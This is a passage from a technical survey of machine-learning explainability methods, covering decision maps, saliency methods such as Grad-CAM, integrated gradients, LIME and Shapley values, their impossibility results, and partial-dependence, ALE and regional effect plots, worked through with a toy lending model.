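
A map can badly misrepresent a good classifier, even on the surface it covers. Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) show this in *ShapDBM* with SVHN, a collection of nearly 100,000 colour photographs of digits. Their neural network classifies 95.3 per cent of the images correctly, but an ordinary map of it, made with t-SNE and DBM's type of inverse projection, consists of many small patches and has an accuracy of 25.3 per cent. A reader who trusted the map would think that the network had learnt very little.

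ShapDBM projects the Shapley values of each image instead of its pixels. These attributions measure how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Two photographs of the digit 2 in different colours can be far apart in input space even though the network relies on the same parts of both, and t-SNE can place them together when it projects their Shapley values. The inverse projection still returns ordinary images, because the network only takes images as input.

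| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, ordinary map | Map accuracy, ShapDBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

Watkin and colleagues compute map accuracy from the network's labels instead of the true ones, so their figures correspond to Wang's data consistency and measure fidelity directly. The new map scores much higher than the ordinary one on SVHN. It scores 5 percentage points lower on MNIST's handwritten digits, which the ordinary map already handled well, and on CIFAR-4, a set of about 24,000 images of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships.

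Both CIFAR-4 maps are poor. A single-colour map would already match about a quarter of the samples. ShapDBM's map placed 94 per cent of the ships in the correct zone but only 16 per cent of the aeroplanes, many of which fell in the ship zone. Watkin and colleagues still consider it the better map because its zones are more compact and its classes better separated. This is a weak argument, because a tidy map that is wrong about more than half of the samples may mislead people more than a visibly flawed one.

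Another problem is that the images from the CIFAR-4 inverse projections didn't resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues reply that a map should explore how the classifier behaves, including far from the data, and needn't reproduce the data. Their reply would be persuasive if people planned to use the network on such images, but the network's label for a blur with no recognisable animal or vehicle is poor evidence of how it treats photographs.

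The SVHN map led to a more useful discovery. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, and when Watkin and colleagues looked at the images in them, they found that the zones differed in brightness. Some contained light digits on dark backgrounds and others dark digits on light backgrounds, while the digit 3 also had a grey zone. The scatterplot without the coloured background suggested only two groups of 3s, because dots covered one another. Anyone can check the differences in brightness against the photographs without trusting the map.

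Watkin and colleagues then trained a network with only the 3s and 7s filtered to remove brightness and keep edges. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, twice the 0.65 points that an earlier team had gained by filtering every digit. The comparison may be unfair, because if Watkin's team also filtered the 3s and 7s in the test set, the filter would have revealed that those images were 3s or 7s. The digit in a new photograph is unknown, so a user couldn't choose to filter only the 3s and 7s.

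Computing the Shapley values took about 21 hours for SVHN and about 5 for CIFAR-4. Much of this time may be avoidable, since a map from 10,000 of the SVHN images took about 3 hours and was 86.2 per cent accurate, slightly more than the full map. ShapDBM produces a different surface, but Watkin and colleagues acknowledge that a map still shows only where this surface cuts the decision boundaries.

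### Moving the surface with LCIP

One response to the surface limitation is to let the user move the surface. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) does this by recovering some of the information that the projection discards. A neural network called an encoder learns a code z of 16 numbers for each sample. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the input from z and the sample's position on the page. A third network is trained to predict the position from z, and the encoder is penalised during training when the prediction succeeds, so z mostly contains what the position leaves out. With handwritten digits, the position mainly determined which digit appeared, and z determined the style of writing.

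A pixel without a sample gets its z by interpolation from the samples. This produces an ordinary fixed surface, much like those of earlier methods. To move it, the user picks a source point s on the page and a target sample t from the data, and then adjusts a slider α. The input at pixel p becomes

decoder(p, z_p + α · K · (z_t − z_s))

where K is 1 at the source and falls towards 0 with distance on the page. At α = 0 nothing changes. Positive values pull the nearby part of the surface towards the target, and negative values push it away. A further setting, σ, controls how far across the page the effect spreads.

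Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on a decision map of a small neural network, using artificial data with three features and six classes. At α = 0.9 and α = −0.8, the surface bulged to opposite sides of its original position, and the colours of the map changed to show how the network labelled inputs there. In tests on other datasets, they moved the surface towards a single target and measured the intrinsic dimension of all its positions together. It rose from about 2 to about 3, as expected when a surface sweeps through a volume.

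This answers part of the objection, because the user can now see inputs that a fixed map could never show, and more targets would add more directions. But the decoder receives only 18 numbers, the two coordinates and the 16 in z, so its outputs cover at most 18 dimensions of an input space that may have hundreds. Each map is also still one surface, so the user has to compare many maps and choose the targets well, just as a reader of the lender's slices has to look through several values of debt. The three-feature demonstration doesn't show whether people could find something like the decision tree's split zone in a space with too many dimensions to draw.

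### In what sense a decision map is global

A decision map is global with respect to a dataset because every sample has a place on it. Data consistency measures how many samples have a place whose colour matches the label the classifier gives them. In the input space, the map covers only a surface, which has no volume, so with respect to that space it is closer to a regional representation. The region it covers is hard to describe in terms of the features.

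Fossemò and colleagues require a global explanation to match the model on X_rel, the inputs that matter for the task. Whether a map does this depends on how well its samples represent those inputs. The ordinary MNIST map comes close if X_rel means digits like those in the dataset, since it agrees with the network on about 96 per cent of them. The pyrite map agreed with its SVM on 90 per cent of the test samples but on no more than 54 per cent of the sedimentary samples from the new deposit. A map should therefore be reported with its data consistency on samples not used to make it, drawn from the population on which people will use the model. Even then, this score supports conclusions about groups of samples more than about the shape of the boundary between them.

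Most of the evidence on decision maps in this section comes from one group of researchers. Telea helped develop DBM and SDBM, supervised Wang's thesis and co-wrote the papers on ShapDBM and LCIP. This makes the surface limitation more credible, because it counts against the group's own methods. The advantages of ShapDBM and LCIP would be more convincing if outside researchers confirmed them.

These researchers mostly judged maps by computed scores and their own inspection. According to Wang, the developers of DBM and SDBM assessed their maps purely by eye, and those of DeepView used two scores. Wang and colleagues did test LCIP with 15 people, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers in visualisation, using generated pictures of animals. Participants identified which of 20 pictures were real only 40 per cent of the time, so the generated ones looked plausible. All of them made a dog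 smile with the slider, although many struggled at first to understand what α and σ meant. None of the tasks involved reading a decision map, so the study didn't test whether people would recognise a false island or realise that a zone might continue beyond the surface.

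## Saliency maps of single inputs

A decision map shows a whole photograph as a single dot. A saliency map covers only that photograph, and is a heatmap of each pixel's contribution to one output, called its attribution.

Methods may define a pixel's "contribution" by the effect of a tiny change to it or of its complete removal, and they may change pixels one at a time or together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to such choices, which users rarely see. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order.

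The lender example from the first section shows that methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. The lender scores applicants by income × savings − 4 × debt and approves those who score above 0. Applicant A has income 8, savings 3 and debt 4, which gives a score of 8.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate a network's score S for a class by a linear function around one image I₀:

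S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. A single backward pass through the network computes all these rates. A colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest in absolute value. A bright pixel therefore means that a small change there would alter the score, but the reader can't tell in which direction or for which colour.

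For A, the gradient is (3, 8, −4) for income, savings and debt, so savings rank first. The bar chart in the first section used the same slopes without their signs, so it doesn't show that debt lowers the score.

The gradient describes only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss a feature that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

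Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives a measure called gradient times input. In a linear model, this is exactly what each feature adds to the score. For A it gives (24, 24, −16), so income and savings tie for first place. These numbers sum to 32, not 8, because the product of income and savings is counted twice, once for each feature.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, applies gradients to an internal layer of a convolutional network. Such a layer consists of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the image the network has detected some learnt pattern. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, with Z cells, and y is the class score, then

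αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ is the average slope of the class score with respect to that feature map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals discarded, so it shows where the network detected patterns that support the class and leaves out evidence against it. The neighbourhood consists of small changes to the layer's values, not to the pixels, so Grad-CAM can't be applied to the lender, which has no layers.

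In the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so a Grad-CAM map has 196 values, which software stretches over the image. The map is blurry but specific to a class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the cat label and the dog for the dog label. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that produces sharper pictures, gave nearly the same map for both labels.

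### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compare the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the average. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

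With a baseline of zero, the point a fraction α of the way to A is (8α, 3α, 4α), and the gradient there is (3α, 8α, −4). The average gradient along the line is (1.5, 4, −4). Multiplying this average by A's values gives the attributions (12, 12, −16). They sum to A's score of 8, and debt's is now the largest in magnitude.

Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients rank A's features in three different ways, and each ranking is correct for what the method measures. Gradients measure the effect of one extra point, which is greatest for savings. Gradient times input measures how far the score would fall if a feature dropped to zero, and here income and savings tie. Integrated gradients divide up the difference in score between A and an applicant who has nothing and owes nothing, and debt comes first.

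Changing the baseline can reverse the signs of the attributions. An applicant at the midpoint of every scale, (5, 5, 5), has a score of 5. With this applicant as the baseline, A's attributions are (12, −13, 4), which sum to 3. Savings now count against A and debt counts in A's favour, because A has less of both than the midpoint applicant. For images, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel to recognise a pupil or a tyre.

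### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to study image classifiers, needs no gradients. It covers one region R of the image, runs the classifier again and records the difference:

attribution of R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Occlusion measures the effect of hiding one region of the input while the rest stays visible. The result depends on the region's size and on what covers it. Setting A's features to zero one at a time gives (24, 24, −16), the same as gradient times input, because the lender's score is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. The two methods usually give different results for a neural network.

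LIME hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure for images:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original.
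5. Fit a linear model g to the classifier's outputs by minimising Σ π(f − g)², using at most K superpixels.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. They describe how the classifier responds to versions of this image with patches missing, and σ sets the weight given to heavily altered versions.

For A, setting features to zero can replace greying out superpixels, which gives eight combinations of kept and zeroed features. If all eight have equal weight, the coefficients are (12, 12, −16), and the fitted model gives A a score of 2 instead of 8. As σ shrinks and the combinations closest to A get most of the weight, the coefficients approach (24, 24, −16). Whether debt has the largest attribution in absolute value therefore depends on σ.

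*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, notes that LIME can score only the regions defined by the superpixel segmentation. If one superpixel contains both a signature and a stamp, LIME can't show which of them the classifier used.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features, the attribution of feature i is

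φᵢ = Σ |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. This is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that feature i makes.

If a missing feature again counts as zero, A's income comes before A's savings in half of the orders and changes nothing, because the product is still zero. In the other half, it adds 24. Income and savings therefore get 12 each and debt gets −16, the same as with integrated gradients.

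Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two features with values 1 and 3. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to the feature with value 1, while Shapley values give each feature half. But *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, such as completeness, tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that a reader can rely on either.

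Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But they are unique only once someone has chosen how to fill in missing features. The values can be drawn from the data independently of the known features, or from those that usually occur with them. Suppose the lender also had each applicant's age on file but ignored it. Age would get no credit under the first option but could get some under the second, because older applicants tend to have more savings.

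Lundberg and Lee also showed that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if a copy with s of the M superpixels visible has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s superpixels. With ten superpixels, a copy with only one visible counts as much as a copy with only one hidden, and 70 times as much as a copy with five visible. Shapley values are therefore local in that they explain one image, but they depend heavily on how the model treats nearly empty images, which it may never have met in training.

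The table shows the results for A:

| Method | Change considered | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One feature, by a tiny amount | 3 | 8 | −4 |
| Gradient × input | The same slope, extended to zero | 24 | 24 | −16 |
| Occlusion | One feature, set to zero | 24 | 24 | −16 |
| LIME | Random sets of features, set to zero | 12 to 24 | 12 to 24 | −16 |
| Integrated gradients | All features together, starting from zero | 12 | 12 | −16 |
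| Shapley values | One feature after another, starting from zero | 12 | 12 | −16 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | As above, starting from (5, 5, 5) | 12 | −13 | 4 |

### Where local validity ends

A's gradient gives the slopes of the plane from the first section, 3 × income + 8 × savings − 4 × debt − 24. For an applicant with income 2, savings 6 and debt 4, the plane predicts a score of 14, which would be comfortably approved. The real score is 2 × 6 − 4 × 4 = −4, and the lender refuses the loan. The error of 18 is the size of the product of the changes in income and savings from A, −6 × 3.

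This linear summary fails when income and savings change together, so distance from A alone doesn't determine where it fails. It is still exact for (2, 3, 4), six points away from A, because savings haven't changed. But suppose A exchanges income for savings one point at a time. Under the summary, each exchange raises the score by 5. The actual score after t exchanges is 8 + 5t − t², which peaks at t = 2.5. After five exchanges, A has become applicant B and the score is back to 8.

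A heatmap does not show these limits, and a neural network has no short formula from which to calculate them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. That would help, although the estimate covers only the kinds of change that LIME made.

### Randomisation tests

A heatmap can look convincing without depending much on the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learnt. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps still outlined objects that the network could no longer recognise.

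Later researchers found problems with the test. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of tasks, not from the methods. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to black pixels whatever the weights are, so the outline of a white digit on a black background survives any randomisation. In 2023 Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score well. They also noted that strong signals from the layers not yet randomised still tend to influence the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Failing the test is still a reason to suspect a method, but passing it is little evidence that a map is faithful.

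### Impossibility results

People often read a positive attribution as meaning that more of the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and Shapley values. (A method is linear here if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.) For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of predicting how the model responds to a change in a feature any better than by random guessing.

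Some attributions depend on a baseline that may be far from the input, so one can give them any chosen values by adjusting the model elsewhere while keeping its behaviour near the input fixed. For example, suppose there is a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. One model outputs x. Another starts at 0, rises by 3 per unit until x = 1 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so any complete method, meaning one whose attributions sum to this change, gives the feature an attribution of 2 in both cases. But increasing x from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the attribution and guesses "rising" with probability p is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p, which is no better than guessing at random without the attribution.

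The same ambiguity could mislead applicant A. A second lender using the formula 1.5 × income + 4 × savings − 4 × debt would also give A a score of 8 and integrated gradients of (12, 12, −16). If A lost a point of savings, this lender would give A a score of 4 and still approve the loan, while the original lender would give A a score of 0 and refuse it.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this unsafe inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit to patients' survival.

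The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a class, and such pairs of models might be rare among networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a result about average performance on polynomial models and with experiments on eight standard datasets, in which these methods could also fail. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for infinitely small changes, and most attribution methods work correctly on linear models. Attributions of 12, 12 and −16 also remain a valid way to divide A's score. But the theorem is a decisive objection to treating the sign of a complete attribution as a prediction.

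Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead. For A, one run with savings of 2 shows whether losing a point would make the model refuse the loan. An attribution can still suggest what to check. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting". A count confirmed the problem. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class.

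*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau's result is unsurprising, because a linear explanation can't be expected to approximate a highly non-linear model. It proves that attributions to individual features also fail on simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the lender example, grouping avoids an arbitrary split of the product. Income and savings together contribute 24 and debt contributes −16, for a total of 8. The reader still has to learn how income and savings work together, and somebody has to find the right groups. *Sum-of-Parts* also promotes a type of network built on such groups.

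*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for features that rise and fall together. Several models can then predict equally well while relying on different features, and no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across all of them and put every pair of features in order. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know which features matter in general, but less so for someone examining a single trained model, because that ranking should change if the model does.

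### Instability between near-identical images

Two images that look the same and get the same label can have different saliency maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse this for a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x). If φ is the gradient map, then for a nearby image x′

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ measures how sharply H curves. If the score bends quickly, a small step can change the slopes a great deal. The bound is only suggestive for real networks, which have many layers and often use functions with corners, where the slope jumps and H″ doesn't exist.

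Bhusal and colleagues also compared training methods on three image datasets, with 1,000 test images from each. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels, and the maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. But they changed more relative to changes in the network's scores. On CIFAR-10, this measure of instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55 for gradients, and smoothing the network's feature maps during adversarial training lowered it only to 2.54. The ordinarily trained network had the most stable maps by this measure in all six comparisons of gradients and integrated gradients. It was also more accurate on ImageNette, a set of photographs, at 96.3 per cent against 66.6 per cent with adversarial training and smoothing.

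An unstable map can still be faithful. If the network's slopes change between two images, an accurate gradient map must change too. Instability can also come from reducing the numbers to a ranking. For an applicant with income 5.1 and savings 5, the lender's slopes are 5 and 5.1, so savings rank first. If the two values are swapped, income ranks first, although each slope changes by only 0.1. In both cases it is a mistake to assume that one map holds for similar inputs. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat, since Sarpong and Commey report that attackers can produce almost any map while barely changing the prediction.

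### Vision transformers and CLIP

Researchers designed many of these methods for convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides an image into patches and computes attention weights, which control how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Attention rollout multiplies these weights across the layers to produce a heatmap. Since it ignores the output layer, it gives the same map for every label and can't show why the network chose one label over another.

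Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, compared seven methods on a transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. Two tests of the same property ranked Grad-CAM and AttnLRP, a method designed for transformers, in opposite orders. The first test removes the highlighted parts first and measures how much of the score remains, so lower is better. Grad-CAM came last in this test, with 0.414 against 0.315 for AttnLRP. The second test adds the highlighted parts first, and higher is better. AttnLRP came last in that one, with 0.552 against 0.820 for Grad-CAM.

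RFEM-Class, which Ayyar and colleagues developed themselves, scored best on both tests, with 0.282 and 0.878. It filters out weak attention and uses gradients to make the map specific to a label. Its lead over the next-best method was much smaller than the variation from image to image. Both tests also share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues identified in 2017. The score may fall because the altered image looks unnatural rather than because an important part is missing.

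In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) tested seven methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. For each concept, such as "Saint Sebastian", Schneider drew a box around the largest highlighted area and compared it with a box drawn by a human annotator. A box counted as correct if the overlap was at least 30 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. The best method, CLIP Surgery, was correct in 29 per cent of cases on one collection of artworks and 52 per cent on the other, compared with 14 and 27 per cent for Grad-CAM. For small objects, CLIP Surgery's rates were 9 and 21 per cent.

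These figures measure whether a map highlights the object, not whether it faithfully shows what the model relied on. A map that misses a saint may be wrong, or it may correctly show that CLIP relied on the background or didn't recognise the saint. Six of the seven methods ran on a convolutional version of CLIP, so the results provide little evidence about transformers. They also may not apply to models that write answers about images, because CLIP only matches images with texts.

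### What a heatmap cannot express

Some features aren't confined to one part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of superpixels can explain the label. Texture is also hard to convey. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". A sharper map may highlight the stripes, but the reader still has to guess whether their pattern or their colour mattered.

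A saliency map can also fail to show how a classifier's output depends on the number of objects. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least three people are visible and 0 otherwise. In a picture of five people, covering any one of them doesn't change the output, so an occlusion map that covers one person at a time is blank. Shapley values give the five people equal credit, but the reader can't tell from this that the threshold is three.

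A heatmap also can't show how regions combine. For example, given a picture with two wheels, one classifier might output 1 if it detects either wheel, and another only if it detects both. Shapley values assign each wheel one half in both cases, so the maps are identical. Occlusion does distinguish the classifiers, since covering one wheel doesn't change the first's output but reduces the second's to 0. However, the first classifier's occlusion map is blank, as if the wheels didn't matter.

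Readers can't tell from a bright region how the model would respond if something else were there. Occlusion shows the effect of covering the region with a plain patch, which may differ from the effect of replacing a dog with a fox. Testing that replacement requires editing the image and running the model again.

Even an accurate answer about the model may be a poor guide to action, because changing one feature in the real world often changes others. If A uses one point of savings to clear one point of debt, the score falls from 8 to 8 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 4, even though the debt's attribution of −16 from a zero baseline makes paying some of it off seem sensible.

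## Combining local explanations into regional and global ones

A saliency map or a set of Shapley values explains one output. To describe a model more broadly, an analyst can compute many local explanations and average them, pick a few representative cases, or sort them into groups. Another option is to fit one simple model to the original model's outputs for a whole dataset.

### Averaging slopes and outputs

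The lender approves applicants whose score, income × savings − 4 × debt, is above 0. As the first section showed, the average slopes over the cube (5 for income, 5 for savings and 4 for debt) don't show that an extra point of income helps applicant B (3, 8, 4) far more than applicant A (8, 3, 4).

A partial-dependence plot averages outputs instead of slopes. To find its height at income v, one sets every applicant's income to v, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and takes the mean:

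PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, savingsᵢ, debtᵢ)

For the lender this is the line 5 × income − 20, because savings average 5 and debt takes off 20 on average. At income 8 the line is at 20, which looks safe, but the lender refuses a quarter of applicants with that income. For example, an applicant with income 8, savings 1 and debt 4 scores −8 and gets no loan.

An average can even hide an effect completely. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, considers a model whose output is x₁ × x₂, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. The partial-dependence plot of x₁ is flat because increasing x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative, and these effects cancel on average. Apley warns against reading such plots on their own when features interact strongly.

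Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid the averaging by drawing one line per applicant. The lender's lines would have slopes from 0 to 10. A reader could see that the average line fits few applicants, but couldn't tell that the slopes differ because of savings.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence is also unreliable when features are correlated, because it combines values that never occur together. Apley generated 200 observations in which two features were nearly equal and the true output was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well but predicted poorly where one feature was high and the other low, because it had no data there. The partial-dependence plots included those predictions and were badly wrong. In 50 repetitions with neural networks, many of the plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

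Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), uses only small changes to real observations:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each observation in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper edge and again at its lower edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

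This takes two runs of the model per observation. A partial-dependence plot with 50 points takes 50.

Suppose every past applicant's savings equalled their income. Between incomes of 8 and 10, the lender's partial-dependence line rises by 10, because it uses the overall average savings of 5. The ALE curve rises by 18, which is correct for people in that range, whose savings average 9. Averaging the scores of real applicants at each income would give a rise of 36, because their savings rise too.

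However, each part of an ALE curve describes different people. The curve rises by 50 between incomes of 0 and 10, but an applicant with savings of 3 would gain only 30 from the same increase in income.

### Averaging Shapley values

Many scientists rank features by their mean absolute Shapley value, since signed values tend to cancel when averaged. When missing features are filled in from the whole cube, the Shapley value of the lender's income is (income − 5) × (savings + 5)/2, which averages zero. The mean absolute values are 12.5, 12.5 and 10, in the same proportions as the average slopes, so like those slopes they don't show the difference between A and B.

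Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that it isn't safe to drop a feature just because it scores zero. Their counterexample uses data arranged in a ring, but four records are enough to show the mechanism. Let the records (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally common, and let the model output x₁ if x₂ is 0 and −3x₁ otherwise. The output then equals x₁ on all four records.

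The Shapley calculation also mixes values from different records. At (1, 0), if only x₁ = 1 is known, the expected output is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. Adding x₁ first therefore changes the expected output from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes it from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0. The other records also give 0, so x₁ has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0 although it determines every output, while the irrelevant x₂ has a value of 0.5.

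Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing Shapley values. This creates records such as (1, 1), where x₁ has a Shapley value of −2, and raises x₁'s mean absolute Shapley value to 0.5. They prove that a feature with a low score on shuffled data has little effect on the output, so it is safe to discard. A high score is harder to interpret. In the four-record example, x₂ still scores 0.5, but only because of combinations that never occur. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when features are highly correlated, importance scores that ignore the correlation often differ drastically from those that account for it.

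### Regional effect plots

An average describes individuals better when they are alike. Splitting the lender's applicants at savings of 5 gives two partial-dependence lines, with slopes of 2.5 and 7.5. For the refused applicant (8, 1, 4), the line for the lower-savings group gives a borderline score of 0, instead of the 20 given by the line for all applicants. With four equal bands of savings, the lowest band's line gives −10, close to the true score of −8.

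*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes GADGET, an algorithm that chooses the splits. The user names the features to plot and the features that might interact with them, and GADGET looks for splits that minimise the variance of the local effects within each region. If the user has named every interacting feature, splitting eventually reduces this variance to zero. For the lender, that happens only when every region contains a single value of savings.

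In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) generalise this and several similar methods. They prove that two attribution methods that fill in missing features the same way can disagree only because of interactions between features. If two methods instead treat interactions the same way, any disagreement comes from correlation between features. GRANITE measures either kind of disagreement and builds a tree of splits to reduce it, for example by bringing the ICE lines closer to their average.

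They tested it on hourly bicycle hire in Washington. Splitting the data by working day separated two patterns that the average effect of the hour had mixed. Hire peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For one type of model, the disagreement between the ICE lines and their average fell to 30 per cent of its original value with one level of splits, 12 per cent with two and 4 per cent with three. They chose the regions without using the test data, so these figures are good evidence that the splits captured real differences in the model's behaviour.

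Three levels of splits can produce eight regions, each with its own set of plots. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly and that smooth changes may need many regions. The lender's income effect changes smoothly with savings. Dividing savings into two, four or eight equal bands leaves 25, 6 or 2 per cent of the variance in the effect's slope within the bands. So the averages soon become accurate, but with eight bands a reader has to compare eight lines instead of reading one product of income and savings. GRANITE can also plot pairs of features together and split only for more complicated interactions. The lender's model then needs no splits, because a coloured grid of income against savings and a line for debt describe the score exactly.

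### Rules with coverage and precision

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, starts from one input and searches for a rule under which the model usually gives the same label. A rule's precision is how often inputs that satisfy it get that label, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, often 95 per cent.

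For applicant A, one such rule is "income above 7, savings above 2.5 and debt of at most 4". Its precision is 100 per cent, because the product of income and savings is at least 17.5 and the penalty is at most 16, and it covers 9 per cent of the cube. Without the condition on debt, coverage rises to 22.5 per cent but precision falls to 93 per cent, below a 95 per cent threshold.

A reader can see from the rule which applicants it applies to, but can't see this from a heatmap or a list of Shapley values. But both percentages depend on which inputs one counts. For photographs, Anchors tests a rule by superimposing parts of the image on other pictures. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) points out that the resulting images are completely unrealistic. A rule that covers a large share of these composites may cover almost no real photographs other than the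 original.

### Choosing representative cases

LIME, which fits a linear model around one input, includes a procedure called submodular pick for choosing which explanations to show. It builds a table W with one row per input and one column per feature, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of input i. The importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ). The value of a set of inputs is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure repeatedly adds the input that raises this total most, and stops when it reaches the number of explanations the user is willing to read.

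This avoids showing ten cases that all depend on the same word. In the lender example, it fails after one case. A's explanation already contains income, savings and debt, so adding B does not raise the total, even though income and savings have the opposite effects in B. The procedure counts which features appear but does not account for how their effects vary.

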